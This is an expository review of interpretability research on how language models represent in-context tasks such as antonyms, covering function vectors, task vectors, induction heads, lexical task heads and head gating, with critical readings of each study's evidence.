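When a model reads "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the residual stream at the final colon must contain some trace of the example pairs. Otherwise, nothing would lead the later layers to favor "small" over "bigger". Todd and colleagues found a way to extract this trace as a single vector and add it to a prompt without examples. Most later work on the question starts from their method.

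### A plain average

In a crude first test, researchers ran GPT-J on a set of antonym prompts and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. Because each prompt has a different cue, such as "big" or "hot", averaging dilutes the individual cues and keeps what the prompts have in common. The researchers then gave GPT-J a new word without any examples and added the average to the stream at the same point. GPT-J answered with the right antonym 24.3% of the time.

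The average must also contain a lot of information unrelated to antonyms, such as the question-and-answer format. To isolate the task signal, Todd and colleagues examined the attention heads, because only heads move information between positions.

### Ten heads and their sum

They rank the heads by the causal indirect effect (CIE), which is the rise in the probability of the correct answer when a head's average output on intact prompts for a task $t$, written $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$, replaces its output on a shuffled prompt. The mean of this rise, first over the shuffled prompts $\tilde p$ for each task and then over all tasks, is the head's average indirect effect, or AIE:

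$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j})\big]$$

The heads with the highest AIE form a set $\mathcal A$, and the sum of their averages is the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

They test the vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last token of another prompt, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$, about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 in GPT-J).

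The ranking for GPT-J covers 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each, or about 200,000 patched runs across the model's 448 heads. For most tasks, the benefit of adding heads levelled off at around ten, so Todd and colleagues use ten. They use more in larger models, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Because the ranking averages over tasks, the method uses the same ten heads for antonyms, capitals and past tenses, and only their outputs differ. The antonym vector is the combined output of these heads, averaged over antonym prompts. If a head had a large effect on antonyms and none on other tasks, the averaging would divide that effect by 18, and the head could easily miss the list. The method is therefore good at finding heads that many tasks share but poor at finding those that serve a single relation.

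The ten heads are mostly in the early-middle layers. From the last token, they attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which in the antonym prompt are "cold" and "short". Induction heads attend in a similar way, but some of the ten don't show this pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

### How well the vector replaces the examples

When the function vector was added at layer 9, GPT-J gave the right antonym for 48.2% of cues without seeing any examples, twice the figure for the plain average. The gap was wider across the six main tasks, where function vectors raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, while the plain average raised it to only 9.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy with function vectors reached 83.8%.

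These percentages count only cues that the model can answer after ten examples, so for antonyms in GPT-J the vector replaces the examples about half the time. It does much better when the prompt contains examples with shuffled answers, raising GPT-J's average over the six tasks from 39.1% to 90.8%. Shuffled examples still show the layout and the kind of word that should come next, and the vector seems to add the missing relation more reliably than it supplies all three alone.

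The vector also works in prompts with a different layout. Across 20 other templates, accuracy without examples averaged 40.0%, though it varied widely between templates. In ordinary sentences, GPT-J produced the antonym 46% to 68% of the time with the antonym vector and less than 3% of the time without it. Even when the sentence was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with the cue in place of x, the model produced the antonym 52.7% of the time. The sentence results aren't directly comparable to the 48.2%, because in those tests Todd and colleagues added the vector again at every new token and counted a success if the antonym appeared anywhere in the next five tokens.

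In GPT-J, the function vectors had little effect for synonyms, athletes and their sports, sentiment, and lowercasing a first letter. The weak result for synonyms is notable because the synonym list comes from the same source as the antonym list and has about as many pairs.

### The words in the vector

The logit lens turns a function vector into a list of words. To find out whether those words are all that matters, Todd and colleagues built new vectors by optimization. One had to reproduce the probabilities of the top 100 words in the list, the other those of all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. They then used the rebuilt vectors in place of the original, on prompts without examples:

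| Task | Top words in the vector | Original | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
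| Capitalise a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |

For most tasks, the top words are possible answers, such as capital cities for the capitals vector. The top words for the antonym vector are about reversal, with "negate" and "destroy" in fourth and fifth place.

A vector that only promotes capitals still scores 58.1%, presumably because a country has only one capital. Promoting "lesser" and "counterpart" almost never produces the right answer, because they are the answer to very few cues. The antonym vector must therefore work mostly through something other than its top 100 words.

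Todd and colleagues conclude more broadly that function vectors contain something beyond their effect on vocabulary, since even the vectors rebuilt from all tokens do worse than the originals. This evidence is weaker, since the rebuilt vectors may have done worse partly because they had the wrong length. Fifty thousand token probabilities far outnumber the vector's coordinates, so they should nearly determine its direction, but they can't determine its length because the output layer normalizes the vector first.

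### Why the effect vanishes in late layers

Adding a function vector has the strongest effect in the early and middle layers and almost no effect in late layers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 80 layers, the effect drops sharply after layer 48.

An antonym vector added after the last layer goes straight to the output layer, where it raises the scores of "lesser" and "counterpart" by about the same amount whether the cue is "big" or "hot". Because the vector is the same for every cue, it can't favour "small" for "big" and "cold" for "hot" unless later layers combine it with the cue, and by about layer 48 too few of the relevant layers remain. The symmetry of antonyms also rules out a fixed shift. The vectors of Merullo and colleagues, by contrast, work best in late layers.

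The decline Todd and colleagues found is steep, and steepest in the largest models. The residual stream usually grows with depth, which could also explain a decline because a vector of constant size makes up a smaller share of the stream in later layers, but that decline should be gradual.

A function vector thus triggers the antonym task without carrying it out. The ten heads supply something like "give the opposite", and other parts of the model turn "big" into "small".

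### Adding and subtracting tasks

If function vectors mark tasks, arithmetic on them might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and extracted vectors for three tasks: copy the first item, copy the last item, and give the capital of the first item. They then combined these vectors to get the capital of the last item:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

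This worked surprisingly well for capitals, where the combined vector scored 60%, against 15% for a function vector extracted directly from the last-capital task and 32% for GPT-J with ten examples. For the antonym of the last item, the combined vector scored 7%, the direct vector 2%, and GPT-J with ten examples only 25%.

Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may be separate mechanisms, which a sum of vectors could trigger together. The capitals result fits this idea, but the antonym result is weak evidence for or against it, because GPT-J fails three quarters of the antonym prompts even with examples. Unlike most of the other scores, the scores for these prompts include the cues the model fails on.

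### Task vectors, and where the method fails

In the same year, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) independently proposed a similar idea in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They suggest that a model compresses the set of examples $S$ into a single "task vector" $\theta(S)$, and that its answer depends only on $\theta(S)$ and the cue $x$. A task vector comes from the whole residual stream at the last token and replaces the stream in the new prompt, whereas a function vector comes from selected heads and adds to the stream.

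*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the same method of ranking heads to relations such as "above" in two models that accept images, OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. Ten heads per relation were again enough, and adding the sum of their outputs worked best in intermediate layers.

Function vectors don't work in every model. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), they could trigger tasks without examples in Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, but not in Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion, even with up to 80 attention heads chosen separately for each task. Gemma 3 may still form a task signal, perhaps one that adding a single vector at the last token cannot reproduce.

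### From ten pairs to one signal

A function vector captures what reaches the last position, but not how ten example pairs combine into one signal. The simplest possibility is that the last position adds the pairs together. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a similar conjecture, that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, tested how far this account holds in Gemma-2 2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. They used five tasks that the model does well, none of them on antonyms: copying, capitalization, past tenses, country capitals, and athletes' sports.

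The researchers treat each cue, answer and separator as a node. A link from node A to node B stands for all of B's attention to A, in every head and layer. To cut a link, they replace the keys and values that B reads from A (the vectors that $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce at A) with those from a prompt with the same layout but random words. Other nodes still read A's original keys and values.

The simplest circuit keeps only the links that carry information from each cue to its answer, and from all the answers and the new cue to the last separator. With every other link cut, Gemma kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalization and country capitals. Bakalova and colleagues then restored links between examples. In most cases, it was enough to link each cue to the next cue and each answer to the next answer, but capitalization needed links between all the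 answers. With ten examples, the resulting circuits recovered at least 90% of normal accuracy on every task, including in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2.

The model therefore seems to work in two stages. In the lower half of the layers, each example takes in information from earlier ones, which Bakalova and colleagues call contextualization. In the middle and upper layers, the last separator gathers the results, which they call aggregation. When they ranked Gemma's heads by the method of Todd and colleagues, most of the top ten for each task belonged to the aggregation links. The function vector is thus probably the output of the second stage, after the examples have affected one another.

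They also worked out what the links carry by replacing only some of the information:

- When the last separator read answers from a different prompt for the same task, accuracy held up. The links from the answers therefore carry the task and not the particular words.
- When it read mismatched pairs of the right types, such as "France" with "London", four of the five tasks failed. Those tasks need the relation itself. The exception was athletes and sports, where the types alone preserved over 90% of accuracy.
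- The links between cues carry what type of word the cues are, such as countries. The links between answers do the same for the answers, and sometimes also carry the task.

One of these tests bears on the looser form of induction that Olsson and colleagues proposed, in which a head matches the current cue to a similar earlier one. If the last separator relied on such similarity, giving it attention keys or queries from another valid prompt should have hurt performance, but it made almost no difference on any task. If the same is true of antonyms, "tall: short" should affect the answer for "big" no more than "hot: cold" does, even though height is closer to size than temperature is.

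### Examples that fit two tasks

Contextualization matters more when the examples are ambiguous. In "France: Paris, Egypt: Cairo, Japan:", both pairs fit "capital of" and "largest city of", and only a pair such as "Australia: Canberra" would distinguish the two. Bakalova and colleagues created the same ambiguity in the past-tense task by using verbs like "put", whose present and past tense are the same, so the pair could also be an example of copying.

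With seven such verbs among ten examples, Gemma still answered correctly 95% of the time. The simplest circuit's accuracy fell from 93% on the normal past-tense task to 56%, and most of its errors were copies. Adding links between neighbouring examples raised its accuracy to 68%, and a fuller set of links, including some through the separators, raised it to 89.9%.

The data suggest that ambiguous examples such as "put: put" change how the model represents the clear ones, rather than the clear examples leading the model to treat "put: put" as a past tense. Replacing what the last separator read from the ambiguous examples had little effect. Replacing what it read from the clear examples caused a drastic drop, even when the replacements came from a prompt with only clear examples. The change in the clear examples apparently lets them outweigh the misleading majority, which a plain sum of ten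 independent examples could not do.

The study covers one model family and five tasks on which the model is nearly perfect. It maps which positions pass information to which, but does not establish what the MLPs and individual heads do with that information.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Function vectors suggest a rival explanation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two explanations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

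They gave every head two scores. The induction score measures how strongly the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, in a sequence of 50 random tokens that repeats once. The function-vector score is the indirect effect defined by Todd and colleagues. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. The scores are still related, since in most models the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

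This correlation matters when researchers remove heads. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of heads with their averages over many tasks, which blurs the task signal and everything else in those outputs. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. They then repeated the test, this time keeping any induction head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and any function-vector head in the top 2% by induction score. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. Earlier researchers may therefore have attributed to induction heads in general an effect that came from a few heads that do both jobs.

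The other reason for the disagreement is that researchers measure different things. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of ordinary text, which shows how much a model benefits from a longer context. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models got larger. So induction heads seem to help with long text, but rather little with working out a relation from ten pairs.

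The comparison between function-vector heads and induction heads is not quite even, because the two scores measure different things. A head gets a high function-vector score by raising the probability of correct answers in prompts with examples, so removing it should hurt performance on such prompts, whereas the induction score depends on where a head attends in random text. Yin and Steinhardt reduce the problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing removal on 19 others, but the two sets of tasks are still similar in kind. Function-vector scores were also low in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and adding function vectors largely failed in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

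In training checkpoints from seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy on prompts with examples began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Many of them had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head shifted from a high function-vector score to a high induction score.

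Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. Heads that seem to switch from induction to function vectors during training may instead do both, with their induction scores falling only because their attention is more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance considerably. But their conjecture doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores during training. A more direct test would be to remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

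### Recognizing a task and learning it

A model could notice what kind of answer the examples have, and it could work out how the answers depend on the cues. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, follow earlier work in calling the first "task recognition" and the second "task learning", and look for heads that do each.

Let $Y$ be the set of possible answers and $u_y$ the column of the output matrix for answer $y$. The recognition score is the length of a head's output $a$ after projection onto the space that these columns span:

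$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert \text{Proj}_Y\, a \rVert$$

The learning score measures how far the head favours the correct answer $y^*$ over the wrong ones, relative to that length:

$$\text{TL}(a) = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\text{TR}(a)}$$

If the possible answers to "big" are "small" and "large", a head that strongly raised both by the same amount would have a high recognition score and a learning score of zero.

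Yang and colleagues used seven classification datasets, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative, with eight examples per prompt. Their main results are for Llama 3 8B, but they also tested models of up to 34 billion parameters. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads instead reduced that share by only about 10% but reduced accuracy by about 30%, because the model mostly still gave a valid label but more often the wrong one.

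Yang and colleagues found a matching result when they altered the prompts. They scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left nothing to learn about how texts relate to labels, and removing the learning heads then had little effect. Recognition heads attend more to the labels in the examples and are much the same across datasets, while learning heads attend more to the new text and vary between datasets.

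The recognition heads overlap heavily with induction heads, and removing induction heads also greatly reduced performance. Yang and colleagues also removed the heads that belong to both groups, which helps explain why their result appears to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's. The type of task probably matters too. A head that copies labels is useful in classification, where the right label is usually already in the prompt, but it is of little use for antonyms, where the prompt doesn't contain the right answer.

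The distinction between task recognition and task learning carries over to word relations better than the particular heads do. The vector that promoted only the top 100 words in the capitals vector amounts to task recognition, and it was enough for most capitals. Recognizing that the answer is an adjective narrows the choice much less for antonyms, so they depend almost entirely on whatever corresponds to task learning. Yang and colleagues' scores might well miss the parts of the model responsible, because they measure a head's direct effect on the output, while the antonym vector works through later layers.

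In one of their own tests, too, the learning heads mattered more when the set of answers was open. They summed the outputs of each group of heads and added each sum to prompts without examples, much as with a function vector. For classification, the sum from the recognition heads raised accuracy to roughly the level reached with examples. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, the sum from the learning heads worked better.

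### Negation in sentences

Antonyms reverse a single word, but negation can apply to a longer phrase. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) asked whether function vectors and task vectors also work for negated sentences. They tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on two tasks, using antonyms from Todd and colleagues' list for comparison. In one task, the models had to find the negation word in a sentence ("not", "no" or "n't"). In the other, they had to mark the scope of the negation, the part of the sentence it applies to. For "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often".

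Finding the negation word looked about as easy as producing antonyms. With ten examples, GPT-J scored 62.0% on negation and 64.5% on antonyms, and Qwen3-4B scored 64.3% and 65.1%. Adding a function vector in the middle layers, or swapping in a task vector in late layers, worked for about 90% of the sentences GPT-J could already answer and about 80% of those Qwen3-4B could.

But always answering "not" would be right for 64.7% of the sentences, slightly more than either model gets right. Many of the sentences that passed the filter probably have "not" as their answer, so a vector that only promotes "not" would do very well on them. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of a signal for "find the negation". Antonyms are a better test in this respect because no single word is the answer to more than a few cues.

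For scope, the vectors worked for 0% to 50% of the sentences, depending on the model and the answer format. Task vectors did better than function vectors, particularly in late layers. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that this is because task vectors replace the stream, which wipes out what earlier layers have computed, while function vectors add to it and leave that in place.

The poor results for scope may be due as much to the format as to negation. When GPT-J had to copy out the words in the scope, it scored 56.9% with ten examples, barely above the 55.7% from always taking everything from the negation word onwards. When the models had to give only the last word of the scope, both scored below the 56.9% from always giving the last word of the sentence. Scope answers can also be several words long, whereas both words in every antonym pair are single tokens.

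## The same task asked by examples and by instructions

The prompts "The antonym of push is" and "hot: cold, tall: short, push:" both have the answer "pull", but the first names the relation and the second only illustrates it. If a model uses the same internal process to answer both, the parts of the model that researchers have found with lists of pairs show how it handles antonyms in general. If it uses different processes, those parts may matter only for lists of pairs.

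### Function vectors from instructions

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, adapted the function-vector method to instructions. The method patches each head's average output into an uninformative prompt. With examples, that prompt can be made by shuffling the answers. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues used one of three substitutes: random tokens about as probable under the model as the instruction, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They had a large Llama model write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best.

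The tests covered about 50 datasets and mostly used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a bare cue raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The vectors worked much better in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, which have only learned to predict text.

Davidson and colleagues selected the 20 heads with the largest causal effect for examples and the 20 for instructions. The two sets shared 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. They conclude that the two kinds of prompt use mostly different heads, which is fair, but the overlap is still well above chance. The 8-billion-parameter models have 1,024 heads, so an overlap of 4 is about ten times the 0.4 expected on average from two random sets of 20. The heads for instructions also had lower scores than those for examples,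 and the effect was spread over more heads, so a cut-off at 20 is more arbitrary for instructions.

In another test, the researchers took the top heads for one kind of prompt and summed those heads' average outputs on the other kind. Accuracy fell every time, but usually less when they used instruction heads with outputs from example prompts than when they used example heads with outputs from instruction prompts. The instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, though a larger one than the example heads play in following instructions. Heads unrelated to either kind of prompt gave no benefit.

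Adding both vectors worked better than adding either alone, except in the base 8-billion-parameter model. This could mean the two vectors carry different information. But for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain comes from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from instruction-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose nearly to the instruction-trained models' level in three base models, but barely rose in the Llama 3.2 models. So at least some base models already have the later parts that respond to an instruction vector, but they don't reliably produce the vector from an instruction.

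### Heads whose outputs name the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more sharing by looking for another kind of head. They are a different team from the one that separated task recognition from task learning. They studied 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. The tasks include antonyms, synonyms, plurals, capitals and the makers of products, but no comparatives. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

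Yang and colleagues started from the observation that models are sensitive to wording. On one set of antonym cues, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B varied by up to a factor of four, depending on the number of examples or the phrasing of the instruction. A model that fails to produce an antonym under one phrasing can thus often produce it under another, and they wanted to find out what changes inside the model.

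They applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last token and looked at the ten highest-scoring words. For every task, they had a list of words that describe it. The antonym list contains "opposite", "opposing", "reverse", some variant spellings and a Chinese character for "reverse". A head names the task on a given prompt if at least one of its ten words is on the list. It counts as a lexical task head for a style of prompt if it does so on at least 10% of the prompts in that style. These are some of the heads they found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

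| Head | Prompt | Words in its output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 13, head 22 | The antonym of push is | opposite, reverse |
| Layer 13, head 22 | narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push: | reverse, opposite |
| Layer 13, head 22 | dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | multiple, extended |
| Layer 17, head 20 | The antonym of push is | opposite, contrary |
| Layer 17, head 20 | A synonym for artistic is | equivalent, essentially |
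| Layer 16, head 25 | The capital city of Japan is | cities, towns |
| Layer 16, head 25 | The company that produces Mini E is | companies, firms |

Each of these heads handles more than one relation. For example, head 20 in layer 17 outputs "opposite" for antonyms and "equivalent" for synonyms, the distinction a model needs to choose between "small" and "large" for "big".

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for examples and instructions. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

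Some of the heads that pass the test on instructions may just be copying a word from the prompt. One of the antonym instructions is "What word is the opposite of the word in the question?", so a head that copied "opposite" from it would pass. Two late heads seem to copy on "The antonym of push is", since their outputs read mainly as "ant", the beginning of "antonym". But copying can't explain why the shared heads output a word for the task on the example prompts, which don't contain one.

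The thresholds are also lenient, and stricter ones leave fewer heads. But Yang and colleagues found a comparable set of heads when they had three other language models write the word lists.

### Whether these heads affect the answer

To test whether the lexical task heads play a causal role, Yang and colleagues gave the model only a cue, such as "Japan:", with nothing to indicate the task. They replaced the heads' outputs with scaled averages of those heads' outputs from prompts that did indicate the task. This raised accuracy by similar amounts whether the averages came from examples or from any of several instructions. Averages from a related task, such as currencies instead of capitals, did not have this effect, so the heads carry something specific to the task.

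The heads recovered between about 10% and about 90% of performance, depending on the task. For the tasks near 10%, most of the task signal is presumably carried by other parts of the model, and Yang and colleagues call this a partial mechanism.

The scaling factor complicates the interpretation because it can push the outputs beyond their normal range. In an experiment with computer code, moderately boosting the heads whose outputs the lens reads as "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90% of the time, but boosting them too strongly made it write "Python" over and over. The words that the lens finds in these outputs can evidently affect the model's answer. For antonyms, however, it is unclear whether later layers use the word "opposite" itself, because promoting only the top words of Todd and colleagues' antonym vector almost never produced the right antonym. Yang and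 colleagues patch a head's whole output, so the part that doesn't read as a word may account for much of the effect here too.

### Weak signals and failed prompts

Lexical task heads may also help explain why models are sensitive to wording. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads than failed prompts did, and the heads' outputs were larger. Adding examples had a similar effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of active heads rose with accuracy.

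Yang and colleagues then tried to repair failed prompts by replacing the lexical task heads' outputs with scaled averages from successful prompts. The model then answered some of the failed prompts correctly. This is better evidence than the correlations. But the model had failed every selected prompt before the change, so any disturbance could only raise accuracy or leave it at zero. Giving the same heads equally strong averages from another task, as in the test with bare cues, would show how much of the repair depends on using averages from the correct task.

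Other failures seem to come from a competing task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" when the intended answer was the car's maker, Dodge. North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from. On such prompts, the heads that name companies were less active than on clear prompts, and the heads that name countries were more active.

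Yang and colleagues found the same pattern with lists of two numbers. Accuracy was 94% when the examples made it clear that the answer was the even number, but 0% when the even number also came first in every example. Counting the answers in the second case as wrong is a little odd, because "choose the first number" fits those examples just as well. Still, the activity of the heads for the two rules changed in the expected directions, so it seems to track which task the model performs.

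### From the task to the answer

Some heads output the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". Yang and colleagues call these retrieval heads and define them by the same thresholds, with the correct answer among the top ten words on at least 10% of the prompts. They propose that lexical task heads guide the retrieval heads. A cue like "Japan" brings up "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos", and the signal for "capital city" narrows these down to "Tokyo". For "push", the signal for "opposite" would favour "pull" over "shove".

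The main evidence that lexical task heads affect retrieval heads comes from the attempts at repair. As Yang and colleagues strengthened the lexical task heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer, and each contributed more to that answer's logit. This shows an effect at least when the lexical task heads are amplified, though it could pass through MLPs or other heads.

Retrieval heads also may not retrieve anything. Suppose an MLP in layer 20 computes "pull" and writes it to the residual stream at the last position. A head in layer 25 that attends to that position could copy "pull", so its output would read as the answer and it would pass the test even though the MLP supplied the word. Strengthening the lexical task heads would make more such heads pass, because the answer would be there to copy.

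The proposed order also cannot hold for every head that meets the definition. One of the heads that name French in the translation task is in layer 31, the model's last layer, so no later head can receive its output. A stronger test would boost the lexical task heads while holding the retrieval heads at their original outputs. If the repairs then disappeared, the effect would have to pass through the retrieval heads. Yang and colleagues report no such test, so their two-step account is plausible but not established.

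### Heads that represent antonymy alike across formats

An attention head's signal for "opposite" can affect the model's output but change with the prompt's format, or remain stable across formats but have little effect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) looked for both kinds of head in four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They tested seven relations, including antonyms and synonyms, in three formats: English pairs, pairs in another language, and English multiple-choice questions. All three formats use examples, so the study compares prompt formats but doesn't test instructions.

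They found the causal heads by patching, much as Todd and colleagues did. To find the stable ones, they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that works as follows:

1. Run the model on 1,050 prompts, 50 for each combination of relation and format, and save the head's output $a_i$ on each prompt $i$.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all.
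3. Mark each pair 1 if both prompts have the same relation, whatever their format, and 0 otherwise.
4. Correlate the similarities with the marks.

$$\text{score}(a) = \rho_{i<k}\Big(\cos(a_i, a_k),\ \mathbb{1}[\text{relation}_i = \text{relation}_k]\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. A head scores well if its output on an English antonym list is more similar to its output on a multiple-choice antonym question than to its output on an English synonym list. The sum of the best-scoring heads' outputs is called a "concept vector".

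The heads that scored highest under the two methods were almost entirely different. The two top-20 lists shared 0, 1, 1 and 4 heads in the four models. The overlap grows with longer lists. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, about three times as many as expected by chance, so heads that score high on one measure tend to score high on the other in that model.

Opiełka and colleagues also found that function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They infer that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than antonymy itself. The cosines don't quite prove this. In the largest Llama model, function vectors from the same type of prompt had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, so format seems to account for most of each vector. If each vector is the sum of orthogonal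 format and relation parts, and the format part makes up 90% of the squared length, then two relations in one format have a cosine of 0.9. One relation in two formats has a cosine of only 0.1, even though its relation part is identical in both. Subtracting each format's average before comparing the vectors would reveal such a shared part.

A shared part like this would also help explain why patching between formats works. When Opiełka and colleagues moved average head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted English lists, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23. In the opposite direction, the effect was only 0.02. Across all six combinations of formats, the top five heads included some of the usual function-vector heads but none of the top five concept-vector heads.

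### Steering towards the antonym

To compare the two kinds of vector in use, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two English–French translations and a new cue. Without intervention, the model tends to continue translating. They then added an antonym vector to see whether it would give the antonym. For the cue "salty", the 70-billion-parameter Llama initially gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table lists the tokens that gained most, in percentage points:

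| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English pairs | sweet (+56) | sweet (+49) |
| French pairs | su (+31), dou (+27) | sweet (+54) |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket (+53) | sweet (+35) |

The tokens "su" and "dou" presumably begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French pairs carries both the relation and the language, while the one from multiple-choice questions mostly triggers the bracket that opens an answer in that format. The concept vector leads to "sweet" each time. This is one cue, but the pattern was similar across relations. Function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, so they don't simply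 promote English words.

Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem able to strengthen an antonym task that the prompt already suggests, but not to introduce the task when the prompt doesn't suggest it. The search for stable heads may also have missed some heads that matter for antonyms, since a head had to separate all seven relations to score well.

### Gating heads

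Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, take another approach, in which an optimizer chooses the heads. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_{\ell j}$ between 0 and 1 and adjust the gates, leaving the model's weights alone, until the correct text is as probable as possible. A gate near 0 then indicates a head that gets in the way. A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head might help or might make no difference. To tell these apart, they add a second term to the loss and fit the gates twice:

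$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G)\ -\ \lambda \sum_{\ell, j} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell j})$$

The inverse sigmoid $\sigma^{-1}$ rises with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ nudges all gates up and a negative one nudges them down. In both fits, the gates stay near 1 for heads that help and near 0 for heads that interfere, while the gates for irrelevant heads move up or down with the sign of $\lambda$.

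Different runs often keep different heads. On a set of syntax problems, only 0.7% of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct helped in all ten runs, but 72.8% helped in at least one. Many subsets of heads seem to be sufficient, and whether a given head matters depends on which others are active. This is a reason not to treat any one list of heads as the circuit for a task.

A model that answers an antonym prompt with ten examples has to infer the task and also produce the antonym, and ordinary gating finds the heads for both together. To separate them, Nam and colleagues express each task in two ways, as ten examples or as an instruction with a single example. They fit one set of gates to preserve performance on one version and destroy it on the other:

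$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}(G) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(G) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(G)$$

Heads that produce the antonym should survive, because both versions need them. Nam and colleagues used six of Todd and colleagues' tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fitting the gates on five tasks and testing them on the sixth. The forgotten version generally collapsed on the sixth task too, so the gates disabled something general about learning from examples or following instructions. Whether the retained version held up depended on the task:

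| Held-out task | Instructions robust after forgetting examples | Examples robust after forgetting instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym | No | No |
| Capitalise a word | No | Yes |
| Country to capital | Yes | No |
| English to French | Yes | Yes |
| Present to past tense | Yes | Yes |
| Singular to plural | No | Yes |

A "No" can mean a partial loss. For plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 21% when the gates removed learning from examples, but accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92% when the gates removed instruction following.

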